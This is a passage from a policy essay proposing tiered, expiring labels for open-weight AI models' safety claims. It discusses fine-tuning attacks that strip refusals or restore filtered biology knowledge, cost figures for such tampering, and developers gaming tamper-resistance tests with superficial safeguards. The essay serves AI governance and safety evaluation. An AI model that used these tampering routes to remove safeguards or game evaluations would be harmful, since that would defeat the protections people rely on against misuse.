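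For a danger claim (level 3), the developer has to publish the danger level before testing begins. The level should be lower than for a closed model with the same abilities, as Tse and colleagues argue, because the developer cannot step in after release. Testers need the weights and any documents the developer filtered out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates such full-access audits and training data curation among the most important techniques, but describes its ratings as best guesses.

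According to the UK AI Security Institute, new agent software and newly discovered ways to draw out abilities or get around safeguards can affect a model's capabilities. Any of these should prompt a new test, even if the expiry date has not arrived.

A misuse claim (level 4) requires a follow-up study that the developer planned before release.

A developer can earn these claims in any combination. A weak model may qualify for a danger claim even if anyone can remove its refusals in minutes. Two other common claims don't get their own level. A developer that says its model lacks dangerous knowledge has to show how hard it is to put the knowledge back, which is a resistance claim. The claim that a model adds little to what is already available becomes easier to make with every release, so it could appear only beside a danger claim, with scores for a fixed older model.

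### A language model with filtered training data

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are among the best candidates for a resistance claim. Their developers and Maiwald and colleagues, who ran the protein-model study, disagree about whether the fine-tuning in the original test was enough to restore the missing knowledge. Outsiders would have had to repeat the test to settle this. If they had done so in August 2025 and agreed with the developers, the label could have read:

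> "In August 2025, outside testers fine-tuned this model on 305 million tokens of biology text, using computing that cost at most $170. This did not fully restore the knowledge filtered out of its training data."

Few companies would advertise the $170 figure. The label could not have included the Oxford press release's claim that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", because the developers had tested only some kinds of tampering.

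A regulator would now have to suspend even the narrower claim. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that a change requiring little compute removed most of the filtered model's measured resistance without changing its answers. However, they used much shorter attacks than those in *Deep Ignorance*, ran each one only three times, and did not report what full recovery would take. Testers would have to repeat the longer attack with this change to find a new figure for the claim.

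Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. In one of their examples, a very simple mathematical model contains no information about its target task and still learns it in a single training step. A developer therefore cannot justify a resistance claim just by proving that it removed the data.

Until someone repeats the longer test, the label could describe only the design and the latest finding:

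> "The developers removed text on dual-use biology from this model's training data. In October 2026, outside testers made a change that required few resources and removed most of the resistance they had measured."

The FDA set a precedent for the second sentence with Apadaz, whose label reports that studies failed to show any deterrence.

### A model released after a worst-case test

OpenAI's researchers reduced the refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b to nearly zero before its release, so the model could not carry a resistance claim. It also couldn't carry the sentence OpenAI would presumably have preferred:

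> "Even after tampering, gpt-oss-120b remains below the 'High' danger level in biology."

OpenAI did reach that conclusion, but it has not published the scores that would count as "High", so nobody outside the company can check it. The evidence supports a narrower sentence:

OpenAI removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals and trained the model on biology tasks. In August 2025, the modified model scored below OpenAI's o3 on three of four main biology tests and one point above it on the fourth.

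The warning would have to add that OpenAI did not train the model on the documents it had filtered out. Strictly, this sentence falls short of a full danger claim, because OpenAI ran the four tests itself and o3's scores are a point of comparison, not an agreed danger level.

The result is also 16 months old, and software for AI agents has improved a lot since then. Anyone with enough money could repeat the test today, since the weights are public. If the model then reached a dangerous score, OpenAI would have to withdraw the sentence, but people would still have their copies of the model.

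### Objections to the scheme

A label can make people think a model is safer than it is. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the UK institute did not intend its evaluations to designate systems as "safe" or "unsafe". To avoid false reassurance, the scheme has no badge or overall grade, and it bans the term "tamper-resistant" on its own. People may still infer more than a label states. Many doctors thought abuse-deterrent opioids were less addictive, even though no label included that claim. A regulator should test draft sentences on the businesses that would rely on them and drop any that those businesses misread. That would reduce the problem, but a salesperson could still shorten the sentence to "government-tested".

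Outdated claims mislead people too. Özcan and colleagues named TAR as a promising approach to building safeguards into open models, while noting that such methods were at an early stage. Qi and colleagues had already reported successful attacks on TAR in December 2024. A public register showing which claims had ended would make such mistakes less likely.

Critics could also object that attackers would learn what works from the test reports. Like the FDA's labels, labels for models could describe the tests in general terms, naming the kind of tampering but not the data or settings. Attackers would learn little from that, because working tools are already public, including the TamperBench code released by Hossain and colleagues. The objection is much stronger when a tester discovers a new and unusually cheap attack. A software company can usually fix a flaw before researchers publish it, but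 nobody can fix weights that people have already downloaded. The regulator could announce that the claim had ended without explaining why, but attackers would infer from the announcement alone that a cheap method exists. This problem has no good solution, but leaving a false claim in place would be worse for the people who rely on it.

Developers may also train their models to pass the test. Casper and colleagues warn that, without common tampering tests, developers may game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Rosati and colleagues made an unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any data or changing the model's answers. A developer could easily do the same and report impressive resistance.

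The best defence is for outside testers to choose some of their attacks after the developer hands over the final weights, and to keep the details secret. According to techUK, the UK institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Secrecy makes results harder for other researchers to check, so a second team should repeat the test before the regulator approves the claim. Even two teams can miss an attack, which is why the claim covers only the methods they used.

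Small developers might not be able to afford the evidence a claim requires. The scheme lets them release a model without making any claim, and free tools reduce the cost of the simpler tests. TamperBench runs a set of attacks from a single script, and Dombrowski and colleagues offer an open-source toolkit for measuring a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier. But a danger claim requires computing and biologists or security experts, which free software does not provide. If customers come to expect the label, a university group without it will be at a disadvantage even when its model is harmless. Public funding for tests would help, though someone would have to choose which models receive it.

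Perhaps no developer will ever earn a misuse claim. No opioid seems to have earned the equivalent statement in more than a decade, even though researchers had far better data on pills than they have on models. The level would still be useful if no one reached it, because it would stop developers from saying that a safeguard "reduces misuse" based on laboratory tests alone. A well-planned study might eventually produce the evidence for fraud or common kinds of hacking. But biological attacks are so rare that no developer will be able to earn the claim for them, and a regulator should say so instead of implying that the evidence is coming.

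### Judging releases only by worst-case danger

A regulator could instead ban resistance claims and assess only what a model can do after tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessment of open-weight models has to cover harm under malicious fine-tuning. Under this approach, developers would get no credit for superficial safeguards, and nobody could mistake a tampering cost of a few hundred dollars for protection.

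Developers who filter their training data still get credit under a worst-case score. If filtering limits the model even after an attacker has spent, say, $1 million on tampering, the score will be lower. If the score is no lower, the filter has not stopped an attacker with that budget. A worst-case score with a clearly stated attacker budget therefore captures most of what matters about resistance when deciding whether to release a model.

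This approach tells customers less. A company choosing between two harmless models may still want to know which one is less likely to lose its refusals when staff fine-tune it on office documents. The approach also requires legal power over releases, which most authorities lack, whereas the FTC can already act against unsupported claims. Experts would also have to agree on a danger level, which the tiered scheme needs only for danger claims.

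### Keeping the riskiest models under managed access

Under managed access, users work with a model while the developer keeps control of the weights. The developer might run it on its own servers or let approved researchers examine it under supervision. The developer could also split the model, so that users run one part and the developer keeps the rest hidden and runs it. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down.

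The main advantage of managed access is that the developer can still correct mistakes. However, the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, requires the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may even undermine safety. Managed access is not fully secure either. Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers sell.

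Managed access can also be a temporary stage before a model's weights are published. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example, although their co-author Z.AI developed it and is not a neutral judge. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then gave other users access through its servers, and finally published the weights. By early October 2026, altered copies were on Hugging Face. The earlier stages gave Z.AI a chance to find problems but could not protect the weights after publication.

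Managed access is clearly better than a resistance claim for a model that reaches the danger level after tampering. The effort that researchers have so far measured for undoing filters would not stop a serious attacker, and a warning on the label would not help the victims. Developers should therefore be allowed to release only models that pass worst-case tests, and the four levels should govern what they say about those models.

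Managed access would keep a dangerous ability out of public hands only until another developer published the weights of a comparable model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the UK institute's finding that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. A company that withholds the weights of a leading model may therefore gain only about half a year. Software companies could use that time to find and fix flaws with the model's help. A longer delay would require other leading developers to withhold their weights too.
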